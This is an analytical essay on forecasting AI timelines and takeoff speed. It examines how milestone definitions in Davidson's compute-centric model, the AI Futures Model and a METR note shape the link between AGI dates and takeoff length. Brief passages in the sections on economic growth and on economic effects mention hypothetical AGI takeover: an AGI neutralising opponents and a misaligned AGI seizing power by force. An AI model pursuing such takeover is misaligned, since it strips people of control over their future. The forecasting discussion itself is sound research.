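To see the effect of each assumption, suppose effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year until AI becomes useful enough to double the pace to 2 OOMs a year. Takeoff starts when the pace doubles.

Suppose AGI is 8 OOMs above today's level. If the start milestone is 4 OOMs below AGI, takeoff starts in year 4, lasts 2 years and reaches AGI in year 6. If the start milestone is only 2 OOMs below AGI, takeoff starts in year 6, lasts 1 year and reaches AGI in year 7. The longer takeoff goes with earlier AGI, as Ward argues.

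If the start milestone is instead fixed at 4 OOMs and the AGI milestone varies, a longer takeoff goes with later AGI. A gap of 4 OOMs gives the same result as before, with AGI in year 6. A gap of 2 OOMs puts AGI at 6 OOMs, so takeoff lasts 1 year and AGI arrives in year 5.

The table adds the same cases without any speed-up.

| Growth after the start | Fixed milestone | Gap | Start | AGI | Takeoff |
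|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM a year | AGI at 8 OOMs | 4 OOMs | Year 4 | Year 8 | 4 years |
| 1 OOM a year | AGI at 8 OOMs | 2 OOMs | Year 6 | Year 8 | 2 years |
| 1 OOM a year | Start at 4 OOMs | 4 OOMs | Year 4 | Year 8 | 4 years |
| 1 OOM a year | Start at 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| 2 OOMs a year | AGI at 8 OOMs | 4 OOMs | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| 2 OOMs a year | AGI at 8 OOMs | 2 OOMs | Year 6 | Year 7 | 1 year |
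| 2 OOMs a year | Start at 4 OOMs | 4 OOMs | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| 2 OOMs a year | Start at 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |

With AGI at 8 OOMs, the gap affects when AGI arrives only if early AI speeds up research, so Ward's conclusion depends on that causal claim. If the start of takeoff is held fixed instead, the opposite conclusion follows without a causal claim, because a longer takeoff from the same start date ends later.

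With the thresholds fixed at 4 and 8 OOMs, doubling the growth rate after the first threshold moves AGI from year 8 to year 6 and shortens takeoff from 4 years to 2. The causal effect behind Ward's argument therefore makes AGI earlier and takeoff faster. Ward still associates earlier AGI with a more gradual takeoff because he compares a wide gap between thresholds with a narrow one. The speed-up saves 2 years when it covers the last 4 OOMs but only 1 year when it covers the last 2, so the world with the wider gap reaches AGI first.

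Most forecasters probably hold neither milestone completely fixed. If somebody decides that the gap is wider than they had thought, they may conclude partly that useful AI is closer and partly that AGI is further away. Let c be the number of OOMs by which they raise the AGI threshold for each OOM they add to the gap, and let m be the growth rate after the start, in OOMs a year. Each OOM added to the gap then changes the AGI date by

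c − 1 + 1/m years

The value of c is 0 if AGI is held fixed and 1 if the start is held fixed. Slower takeoff goes with later AGI if the AGI threshold is raised by more than c = 1 − 1/m, and with earlier AGI if it is raised by less. This break-even point is half an OOM when the pace doubles, and it is higher when the speed-up is stronger.

In the same toy case, the correlation between the AGI date and takeoff duration reverses if the difficulty of AGI is also uncertain. If we add two futures in which AGI is only 4 OOMs away, with gaps of 2 and 1 OOMs, AGI arrives in year 3 after a 1-year takeoff in the first, and in year 3.5 after a six-month takeoff in the second. At each level of difficulty, the longer takeoff still goes with earlier AGI. But across these two futures and the two with AGI at 8 OOMs, the correlation is about +0.5, so earlier AGI tends to go with faster takeoff.

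### How Davidson's model places the milestones

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which accompanies his Open Philanthropy report, quantifies Ward's comparison. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the research group Epoch AI, introduces a website where anyone can adjust the settings and see how the dates change. Epoch AI also wrote the code.

Davidson first sets the end of the takeoff by estimating how many floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, it would take to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. His median estimate is 10³⁶ FLOP. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method to Bio Anchors, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated the requirement by comparison with the human brain.

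He then divides the AGI requirement by what he calls the effective FLOP gap, the ratio of the effective compute needed for AGI to that needed for AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess for the gap is 10,000, or 4 OOMs, so he puts the 20% milestone at 10³². He interpolates the requirements for levels between 20% and 100%.

From there the simulation moves forward in small steps. At each step, the effective compute in the largest training run determines how many tasks AI can automate. Automation speeds up research on algorithms and chips and increases world output, which raises the effective compute available at the next step. In his January 2023 post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. He also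 assumes that investment surges once AI can automate a few per cent of the economy. In his best-guess scenario, automation shortens the takeoff from about 12 years to about 5.

Because the AGI requirement is set first, widening the gap leaves that requirement unchanged and moves useful AI closer to the present. Research speeds up and investors notice sooner, so AGI arrives earlier, after a longer takeoff. Davidson reports that if he keeps the difficulty of AGI constant and makes takeoff two years shorter, AGI comes three years later. The 20% milestone must therefore come five years later.

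The toy case gives exactly this trade-off if growth after the start is 2.5 times as fast as before. Narrowing the gap by 5 OOMs then delays the start by 5 years, shortens takeoff by 2 and delays AGI by 3. In Davidson's simulations, automation also speeds up takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. The match may be partly luck, since growth in his model changes continuously and investment jumps as well. Still, it suggests that most of the trade-off comes from the simple mechanism Ward described.

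In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer who had trouble getting used to the result writes that the counterintuitive "shorter FLOP gap = longer AGI timelines" keeps coming up, and advises Davidson to point it out wherever it might confuse people. Davidson's labels make the result harder to follow, because he calls a parameter value "aggressive" if it speeds up takeoff, even when it delays AGI, as a small gap does. But I suspect most people would find the result counterintuitive even without these labels.

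The phrase "a shorter gap" suggests that AGI will arrive sooner, which is true if the date of the useful AI that precedes it is held fixed.

Davidson also considers that picture when he sets out the strongest case for a slow takeoff in his Open Philanthropy report. He suggests using the gap to put a lower limit on the AGI requirement, instead of using the requirement to put an upper limit on the gap. He thought that scaling up the best AI of the time 300-fold, to about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, would not enable it to perform 20% of tasks. If so, AGI needs more than 10³¹ FLOP if the gap is 4 OOMs and more than 10³⁵ if it is 8. Each OOM added to the gap raises the minimum by an OOM, so evidence for a slower takeoff is also evidence for later AGI.

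This matters because the gap's size is so uncertain. Davidson considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more jumps like that might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, for a gap of about 5 OOMs. Extrapolating from the relationship between brain size and IQ gives only about 2. The reviewer objects that the gap should run from the easiest economically useful task for AI to the hardest, so figures like the one from brain size are at best lower bounds. On this view, Davidson should give more weight to the largest lower bound instead of averaging them.

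Suppose Davidson accepted this and widened the gap to 6 OOMs. If he kept AGI at 10³⁶, the 20% milestone would move down to 10³⁰ and AGI would come earlier. If he kept the 20% milestone at 10³², AGI would move up to 10³⁸ and come later. The reviewer argues about the distance between the milestones and gives no reason to hold one fixed rather than the other.

### Which effect wins in the simulations

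Davidson's post makes two claims that link timelines and takeoff speed in opposite directions. The first is that slower takeoff brings earlier AGI if difficulty is held constant. The second is that the easier AGI is to develop, the faster takeoff will be. The gap can't be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI, which is shorter if AGI is easy. Developers will also be using a smaller share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so they can scale up quickly by using more of them.

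When he varies the difficulty, the second claim wins. With a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median date for full automation moves from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff shortens from 2.9 years to 1.7. The same pattern appears in three scenarios that he compares with Bio Anchors:

| FLOP to train AGI | Effective FLOP gap | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 OOMs | 2038 |
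| 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 OOMs | 2050 |

From the top row to the bottom, the AGI requirement rises by 6 OOMs while the gap widens by 3, so c is 2. This is well above the break-even point of 0.6 for a speed-up of 2.5, so the wider gap goes with later AGI.

For the main results, Davidson and Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn settings, and two of their choices strengthen the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. They partly correlated the AGI requirement with the gap, because if AGI takes more compute to train, AI trained with much less compute is more likely to be able to do 20% of tasks. They also redrew the other settings whenever a simulation implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This removes combinations of a low requirement and a wide gap, which would produce early AGI and a slow takeoff,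 and lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

The redrawing depends on a fact about AI at the time, and the correlation depends on a belief about how training works, so neither choice is a matter of definition. Davidson suspects that he made the correlations between his settings too strong, so the link in his results may be too strong as well.

Epoch AI's *Monte Carlo analysis* reports the spread of each date and duration separately. The middle 60% of simulations reach the 20% milestone between 2030 and 2059, a range of 29 years, and full automation between 2033 and 2070, a range of 37 years. If the date of full automation also has the larger variance, the identities in the previous section imply that takeoff duration is positively correlated with that date. The ranges don't show whether duration is positively or negatively correlated with the date of the 20% milestone. The median takeoff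 is 2.9 years even though the two milestones' median dates are five years apart, so it can't be found by subtracting one median date from the other.

The reviewer asked Davidson how each setting correlated with takeoff speed and with the AGI date across all the simulations. Those correlations would show which settings speed up or slow both takeoff and the arrival of AGI, and which, like the gap, speed up one while slowing the other.

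The model's dates look late in light of newer evidence. Its median date for full automation of research and development on AI software and hardware is 2043, with a 10% chance by the middle of 2029. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected AI to be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A 2027 date is in the earliest tenth of Davidson's simulations, though his milestone is somewhat stricter because it includes research on chips.

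Davidson had noted one possible reason. He assumed that algorithms for training AGI double in efficiency every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields suggested one to two years. He wrote that a less cautious assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years and also speed up takeoff. This is therefore a real link between timelines and takeoff speed.

If AGI arrives earlier than Davidson's model predicts, takeoff could be shorter or longer than he predicted, depending on why the model was wrong. Takeoff should be shorter if AGI is easier than he thought or algorithms improve faster. It should be longer if AGI is as hard as he thought but AI became useful for research sooner than he expected.

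### Moving a label or changing the facts

In Davidson's model, the effective FLOP gap determines both how soon AI becomes useful, which is a claim about the world, and when takeoff is counted as starting, which is a choice of definition. We can separate these two effects in the toy case.

If the speed-up stays at 4 OOMs and AGI at 8, but we define takeoff as starting at 5 OOMs, then takeoff starts 4.5 years from now. AGI still arrives 6 years from now, because changing the definition doesn't change the pace of research. Takeoff therefore lasts 1.5 years instead of 2. If AI actually doesn't become useful until 5 OOMs, the speed-up itself comes later, so takeoff starts after 5 years and AGI arrives after 6.5. Takeoff again lasts 1.5 years, but AGI arrives six months later. Ward's argument applies only to this second change.

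Changing the definition of AGI, which marks the end of the takeoff, can produce the same forecast as changing a belief about how many OOMs AGI requires. With the speed-up at 4 OOMs, a forecaster who adopts a milder definition of AGI, met at 6 OOMs, will predict AGI in year 5 after a 1-year takeoff. A forecaster who keeps the strict definition but thinks it takes only 6 OOMs to meet will predict the same. They still disagree about when AI will meet the strict definition, which the first expects in year 6 and the second in year 5.

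While both milestones lie in the future, a forecaster can reasonably hold fixed whichever one they know more about. Once the start milestone has passed, its date is known, so each extra year of takeoff puts AGI a year later. Ward's comparison would still hold between our world and one in which useful AI had arrived at some other time, but learning that takeoff will be slow would no longer be a reason to expect AGI sooner.

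## Milestones that require every task, a low cost or an economic effect

Davidson defines takeoff as ending when AI could automate every cognitive task, and Toby Walsh won't accept that AGI has arrived while an eight-year-old can still do something that AI can't. A milestone defined this way is reached only when AI can do the last task, however early it mastered the rest. Other definitions limit how much the AI may cost to run, or require it to have had some effect on the economy. Such requirements change the date of the milestone, and therefore the length of any takeoff that starts or ends there.

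### The last task

Suppose that cognitive work consists of ten equally valuable tasks and that AI masters one every six months, the first in year 3.5 and the last in year 8. AI reaches 20% of tasks in year 4 and 100% in year 8, so takeoff by Davidson's measure lasts four years. If AI instead masters the tenth task in year 14, takeoff lasts ten years, even though AI masters the other nine on the same schedule and still reaches 90% in year 7.5.

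AI's abilities in 2026 are uneven enough for this to matter. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents at AI companies complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress takes few resources to verify. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling an adversary. Redwood Research expects AI to have a time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, but puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 slightly below 30%.

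The gap between automating most tasks and automating all of them can last a long time. Davidson suggests that we may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most of them worked in agriculture, using methods that bring us nowhere near automating everything.

The list of tasks can also change. Davidson fixes his list as of 2020, but in his Open Philanthropy report he admits that the real economy keeps adding new tasks, and that AI will help to add them. Automation can also make the remaining tasks harder to automate fully. If AI starts writing all the email and the people who used to write it move into programming, AI has to replace more programmers.

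If takeoff starts at AGI, requiring AGI to do every task shortens the takeoff instead. By the time AI learns the last task that humans do better, it may be far ahead of them at everything else, and superintelligence may follow within weeks or even come first. The AI Futures Model requires ASI to be much better than the best humans at *virtually* all cognitive tasks, so a system could qualify as ASI and still fail at one of Walsh's trivial tasks. It would then be a superintelligence before it was an AGI, and the takeoff would have a negative length.

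### What each extra nine costs

The share of tasks that AI can do probably rises more smoothly than in the ten-task example. The simplest S-shaped curve for it is the logistic:

share automated = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−kx))

Here x is capability, measured from the point at which AI can do half of the tasks, and k sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging the formula gives kx as the natural logarithm of the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. At 20% that ratio is 1 to 4, so kx is −1.4. At 90% it is 9 to 1, so kx is 2.2. Getting from 20% to 90% therefore takes 3.6/k units of capability, while getting to 99% takes 6.0/k and getting to 99.9% takes 8.3/k. Each further nine takes another 2.3/k, and the curve never reaches 100%, because near 100% each unit of capability automates about the same fraction of the remaining tasks.

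Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note on a simpler timelines model, gives figures in the comments that can be used to convert these distances into years. If AI had automated 20% of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the ratio of automated to unautomated work rose from 0.25 to 0.6, which adds 0.88 to kx. If kx keeps rising by 0.88 a year, the dates are as follows.

| End milestone | Capability needed from 20% | Years from 20% | Date |
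|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6/k | 4.1 | Early 2029 |
| 95% | 4.3/k | 4.9 | End of 2029 |
| 99% | 6.0/k | 6.8 | Late 2031 |
| 99.9% | 8.3/k | 9.5 | Mid-2034 |
| 100% | No finite amount | – | Never |

Kwa had taken the second figure from the AI Futures Model's website, and one of that model's developers replied that the website was out of date. The corrected estimate implies 44% automation at the start of 2026. That makes the curve steeper, so automation reaches 99% in early 2030 and 99.9% two years later.

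The model in METR's note uses the same curve but lets the pace of progress change. Its x is the natural logarithm of effective compute, and 1/k lies between 1.5 and 4.2, so each extra nine takes roughly 1.5 to 4.2 OOMs of effective compute. At the top of that range, a single nine takes about as many OOMs as Davidson's whole effective FLOP gap. Automation helps to produce this growth in effective compute. When AI does 90% of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 10% and put ten times as much labour into each, and at 99% they can put in a hundred times as much. Research also needs computing power, so each tenfold gain in labour multiplies research output by only about 1.25 to 2.2. The model also assumes that better algorithms get harder to find and that growth in computing power slows after 2029, both of which slow progress.

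Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, so the world changes enormously even though AI never reaches 100% automation. Kwa's model has 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33, and it took about 15 hours to build and write up. A shallower curve and faster diminishing returns delay the date most. One of the AI Futures Model's developers called the result "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would come before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model. He also agreed with a commenter that the shape of the curve matters a lot, and asked for ideas on measuring it.

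Newer evidence suggests that the date is too late. Kwa assumed that AI was multiplying researchers' output by 1.33 to 2 in January 2026. In July, Kwa (2026) used the amount of code Anthropic merges to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. Kwa's date is also five years later than the date Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave in November for full automation. The different milestone definitions can't explain this gap, because full automation is stricter and would come later on the same path.

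The ordinary curve never reaches 100%, so the AI Futures Model gives its curve for coding a ceiling of 105%. AI can't do more than 100% of the coding, but the higher ceiling lets the curve cross 100% at a definite level of capability. With the same k, getting from 20% to 100% takes 4.4/k units of capability, which is less than the ordinary curve needs to get from 20% to 99%. A ceiling of 101% would raise this to 6.0/k, and one of 110% would lower it to 3.8/k. The choice of 105% is somewhat arbitrary, as Kwa says, but anyone who thinks AI will eventually do all coding, as the model's developers do, needs some ceiling above 100%.

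### How much is "virtually all"?

Most definitions of AGI require AI to do almost, but not quite, every task. The AI Futures Project defines it as AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". A reader of the project's blog objected that this definition is useless until somebody puts a number on "virtually". The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, since reaching 99% is much harder than reaching 98%.

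The analogy is a good one, because each extra nine multiplies the energy a spaceship needs by about three to five, and in Kwa's model it multiplies the effective compute by something between 30 and 16,000. On the table's dates, AI can do "virtually all" tasks by the end of 2029 if the phrase means 95%, and by the middle of 2034 if it means 99.9%. That gap of four and a half years is longer than the takeoff from AC to ASI that Lifland thought most likely. But "useless" is too strong, because a forecaster can publish dates for both 95% and 99.9%, and the two may be only months apart if progress is fast enough by then.

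AC is defined by a company's choice between its human software engineers and its coding AI, with no percentage involved. Another reader pointed out that no company faces this choice, and that there is a wide range between a company that could survive firing its engineers and one that has already fired them because they weren't worth their salaries. Someone from the group acknowledged the weakness and asked for a better idea, saying that the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. A third reader suggested using the point when spending on AI reaches some fraction of the company's payroll.

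### What the AI may cost

Spending is easier to measure than a hypothetical choice, but it may be a poor guide to ability. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than humans or can't do it at all. A company can therefore solve many problems for little money, after which spending more doesn't help. If that continues, AI could take over most of a company's coding while spending on AI stayed small relative to payroll, and the reader's milestone would come late or never.

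A definition can also include cost directly. One commenter imagined a world in which AC arrives in 2031 but companies can't afford to deploy it until 2035. Lifland replied that AC's definition includes efficiency, so in that world a very expensive replication of AC's abilities arrives in 2031 and AC itself arrives in 2035. Both descriptions fit the same history, but if superintelligence then arrived in 2036, takeoff would last five years by the commenter's description and one year by Lifland's.

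The commenter also supposed that the price of a given level of intelligence falls by 90% a year. At that rate, a system that costs ten times as much as the people it replaces becomes competitive after one year, and a four-year wait implies a system that starts at 10,000 times the human cost. Cunningham's evidence makes that look unlikely, since he finds relatively few tasks that agents can do only at more than human cost. Lifland similarly thinks that most of the relevant recent progress has not come from spending more each time a model runs. He notes that GPT-4o's time horizon levelled off at about ten minutes however much text it generated, while GPT-5's passed two hours.

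The philosopher Toby Ord describes a case in which cost would matter more. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete and the cost of running them both triple each year, agents stay equally competitive with humans. If the cost grows faster than the length, the best agents become less competitive even as they complete longer tasks. A milestone that doesn't require a low cost would then come well before one that does, and a takeoff measured from the later milestone would look much shorter.

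In July, METR (2026) set out a way to include cost in the measure of ability. For each agent, METR finds the level of spending that leaves the user best off, then finds the score that would leave the user equally well off if it were free. A milestone that uses this adjusted score needs no separate limit on cost.

Davidson's phrase "could readily automate" covers cost only in part. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their engineering and workflows, and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson otherwise ignores the cost of running the AI, because renting enough chips to match a human brain already cost about $10 an hour. He acknowledges in a footnote that the first AI able to do a valuable task may be very expensive. In that case, he writes, the date when automation becomes profitable is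 more meaningful than the date when AI can first do the task.

Waiting for enough computing power to run the necessary copies probably adds little to the duration. In Davidson's simulations, the world can typically run 10 billion AGIs less than two years after training the first one.

### Takeoff measured by economic growth

Under Christiano's rule, a takeoff counts as slow only if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so the definition of AGI doesn't affect the classification. Davidson restates the rule as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in eight years and then again in two, the ratio is 4, which he calls fast. He calls a ratio of 2 or less slow. The five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that the ratios during takeoff would be about 2, whereas Davidson expects a couple of them to be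 3 or 4.

But the rule links early arrival to fast takeoff in another way. Suppose that superintelligence arrives at the end of 2028 and world output doubles during 2029. If output grew by 3% in each of 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to complete a four-year doubling before 2029. Kokotajlo expects a fast takeoff by this rule essentially because weaker AI has little time to spread through the economy if superintelligence is only a few years away. If superintelligence arrived in 2040 instead, AI like today's would have had more than a decade to spread.

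Even gradual improvement in AI can produce a fast takeoff by this measure. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI may have little effect on world output until it is nearly transformative, because the part of the economy it drives starts so small. A reply to it works out when this happens. If AI output adds to human output and triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to match human output. With a little human growth as well, world output had already doubled in that time, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

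If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces half as much as humans do. World output has grown by only about half over the previous four years, plus whatever humans added, so takeoff counts as fast. Lifland and colleagues report that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, and their median estimate of the leading company's current growth is five- to sevenfold. Revenue is not output, and growth will presumably slow as AI takes a larger share of the economy. But if growth stayed above threefold a year until AI rivalled human output, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's rule, however gradually the models improved.

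Kokotajlo thinks world output is the wrong thing to measure. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and he argues that this could come years before growth accelerates. Automating millions of jobs requires AI that is cheaper than people, but a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to control a political faction. He cites European conquest as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. A commenter replied that growth was already unusually fast by 1700, citing Britain's population, which grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, up from 0.14% over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought.

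Kokotajlo's argument doesn't depend on that example, because rapid economic growth and danger can each occur without the other. In one of his scenarios, the first AGI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It neutralises its opponents quickly but is too expensive to transform the economy for years, so takeoff measured by output is "slow" even though the takeover was over almost at once. He would rather judge speed by whether there are warning shots, how many groups have advanced AI, and how worried people are before the point of no return. He admits that these conditions are imprecise, which makes them hard to use in a forecast.

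Davidson keeps measures of output but puts more weight on capability. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold until physical capital or technology catches up, so an enormous increase in AI's abilities could raise growth only modestly. It might not raise growth at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until advanced AI kills everyone. If he's right, neither of Christiano's doublings will happen, and Christiano's rule can't classify the takeoff.

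### When the end milestone is an effect

Davidson distinguishes between a takeoff in capabilities (what AI could do) and a takeoff in impact (what it has changed). His median of about three years is for capabilities. He guesses that, if AI does what people intend, deployment will take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, because businesses adapt slowly and workers and regulators may resist.

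To see what happens when a forecast mixes capability and deployment, suppose AI can do 20% of tasks in year 0 and all of them in year 3, and employers have handed over 20% to it by year 2 and 95% by year 12. The deployment years are made up, except for the ten-year gap between them.

| Start milestone | End milestone | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do 20% (year 0) | AI could do 100% (year 3) | 3 years |
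| AI does 20% (year 2) | AI does 95% (year 12) | 10 years |
| AI could do 20% (year 0) | AI does 95% (year 12) | 12 years |
| AI does 20% (year 2) | AI could do 100% (year 3) | 1 year |

If both milestones are economic effects, the length of takeoff changes only by the difference between their lags behind capabilities. If takeoff starts at a capability and ends at an effect, it includes the entire lag before that effect. Davidson notes that lags could shrink as AI improves, which would make takeoff faster in impact than in capabilities. In his extreme case, regulation prevents almost any economic effect until a misaligned AGI takes over by force.

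Models that predict output need further assumptions about how the economy responds. In Epoch AI's GATE model, investment pays for computing power, which automates tasks and raises output, and some of that output is reinvested. Users can choose whether workers are able to move to other tasks after AI takes over their old ones. If they can't, the same amount of automation presumably adds less to output, so a milestone defined by growth comes later.

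Disagreement about adoption can therefore produce a correlation among people who agree about AI's capabilities. If they measure takeoff from the date AI gains a capability to the date it has an economic effect, those who expect slower adoption will forecast a longer takeoff. If they also quote the date of the economic effect as their timeline, they will forecast a later arrival too, and the correlation between arrival date and takeoff length is +1. If they quote the date of the initial capability instead, they all give the same arrival date and there is no correlation. If takeoff starts with an economic effect and ends with a capability, slow adoption delays the start but not the end, so later arrival goes with faster takeoff.

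## How milestones are placed in the AI Futures Model

Every milestone in the AI Futures Model is something AI could do, so slow adoption can't delay any of them. Each simulation computes a whole path of AI progress, which gives dates for AC, SAR, TED-AI and ASI. Some inputs set how fast AI progresses along that path, while others only set how far along it a milestone lies. The two kinds of input affect the correlation between timelines and takeoff speed differently.

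### From coding to superintelligence

The model divides AI research into coding and research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. AI reaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone when it takes over the coding. It then reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone when its research taste also matches that of the best human researcher. After that, AI does the research alone, and the model tracks how quickly it improves itself.

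The AI Futures Project gives each milestone a test, and one or more inputs determine where on the path AI passes it.

| Milestone | Test | What locates it |
|---|---|---|
| AC | With 5% of the company's computing power, AI alone codes as productively as today's human coders would without AI | A time horizon, a level of coding uplift or a level of revenue |
| SAR | With 1% of the computing power, AI's taste is as good as if every researcher matched the best one | Taste when AC arrives, and how fast taste improves |
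| TED-AI | AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation | A number of steps above SAR |
| ASI | AI could do the same, but at a level far above the best humans | Twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional |

The model's footnotes define "virtually all" with a number, though a reader of the blog called the phrase useless without one. The TED-AI test also limits computing power, since the AI must be able to do any 10% of the jobs using half of the country's AI computing power.

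To measure the gap in the ASI test, the group finds the percentile an AI would hold among humans and converts it into standard deviations on a normal curve. The easiest example is the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), a milestone between SAR and ASI that concerns only research taste. The model puts the best researcher at a company about 3.1 standard deviations above the median one. A SIAR has to be twice that distance above the best, or 9.3 standard deviations above the median. Fewer than one person in 10²⁰ would be that good, so the group imagines drawing researchers from many parallel Earths.

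The "median professional" is also hypothetical, defined as the median worker in a job if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for it. The group notes that without this adjustment, the requirement could vary a lot with the size and competence of each profession.

Twice the gap is a choice, and we can estimate what it costs. The group's median estimates make the best researcher's experiments about four times as valuable as the median researcher's. Another two gaps multiply that by 16, which is four doublings. If a SIAR had to be only one gap above the best researcher, two doublings would be enough. When each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, the first two take 41% of the time that all four take. When each takes 30% less time, they take 67%. The easier definition would therefore shorten the stage from SAR to SIAR by more than half on the slowing path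 and by a third on the accelerating one. (This ignores growth in computing power and any limit to taste.)

### Locating the Automated Coder

The model originally placed AC by the time horizon it required. In April 2026 Kokotajlo thought AC required a horizon of one year at an 80% success rate, while Lifland thought it required 125 years. Lifland, replying to a reader of the AI Futures Project blog, started from Kokotajlo's settings and changed them one at a time. Replacing Kokotajlo's present doubling time of 4 months with his own 4.5 moved the forecast for AC from June to October 2028. Raising the required horizon from 1 to 125 years then moved it to December 2029, a month later than the forecast with all of Lifland's own settings.

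A factor of 125 is about seven doublings. At 4.5 months each, they would take 31 months, but in the model they take 14 months, or two months each on average, because the time horizon's doubling time shrinks.

Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same definition of AC but disagree about what time horizon a system that meets it will have. Lifland thinks this is partly because he expects AC to need more reliability and to face longer tasks than Kokotajlo does. But the length of a task depends on how we count the time of people working in parallel. If 50 engineers spend two years on a project, the task is two years long in calendar time but a hundred years long in total labor, a difference of nearly six doublings. Some of the gap between 1 and 125 years may therefore come from different ways of counting. Kokotajlo also argues that AC only has to handle tasks long enough for its time horizon to start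 growing faster than the length of the tasks it faces. Lifland writes that he doesn't fully understand this argument.

Shortly before, Kokotajlo had cut his own threshold from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or roughly three to six months if each doubling takes two to four months. In the same update, his median date for AC moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Most of that change therefore came from new data and a faster trend, and perhaps a sixth to a third came from the lower threshold.

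By August the group preferred coding uplift. Kokotajlo's simple rule, in which uplift minus 1 keeps doubling, gives 21 months to AC at his threshold of 20 and 25 months at the full model's median of 32. The group expects the true threshold to be somewhat below 32, because the full model ignores the possibility of using AI on coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. The full model calculates the 32 rather than taking it as an input. The user enters today's uplift and its doubling time, and the model works out the level of capability at which AI can do all the coding.

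The choice between 20 and 32 matters less than the estimates of where we are now and how fast uplift is growing.

| Uplift now | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift at AC | Months to AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |

The 4 is the average answer in an April survey of Anthropic's staff, and the 1.2 is the upper end of what METR measured in a study. The AI Futures Project suspects that the staff overestimate. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from the staff surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to other researchers who think it is longer.

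Readers have questioned whether any amount of uplift implies AC. One pointed out that however much AI multiplies the work of human coders, no work gets done without them unless the AI can work alone. If AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the remaining 5%, they finish projects 20 times as fast. But if the company fires them, that 5% never gets done, so the company would rather give up the AI than the people, and AC has not arrived. On a forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another reader asked whether AI could speed up development 10 or 100 times before companies could lay off their engineers. The uplift rule works only if AI masters the last few tasks soon after the others.

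The third way to estimate when AC will arrive is by revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each author guesses how much revenue the company will have when AC arrives. At the five- to sevenfold yearly growth they now expect, doubling that guess moves the forecast date back by four to five months. Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement makes his forecast more credible, but less so than if the methods were independent, because he chose the thresholds for all three. The group concedes that its authors may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift rule before he chose his own settings for the full one.

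### Does a later AC shorten the takeoff?

Raising the uplift threshold from 20 to 32 shortens the takeoff only if the date of ASI stays the same, and in the full model that date probably changes too.

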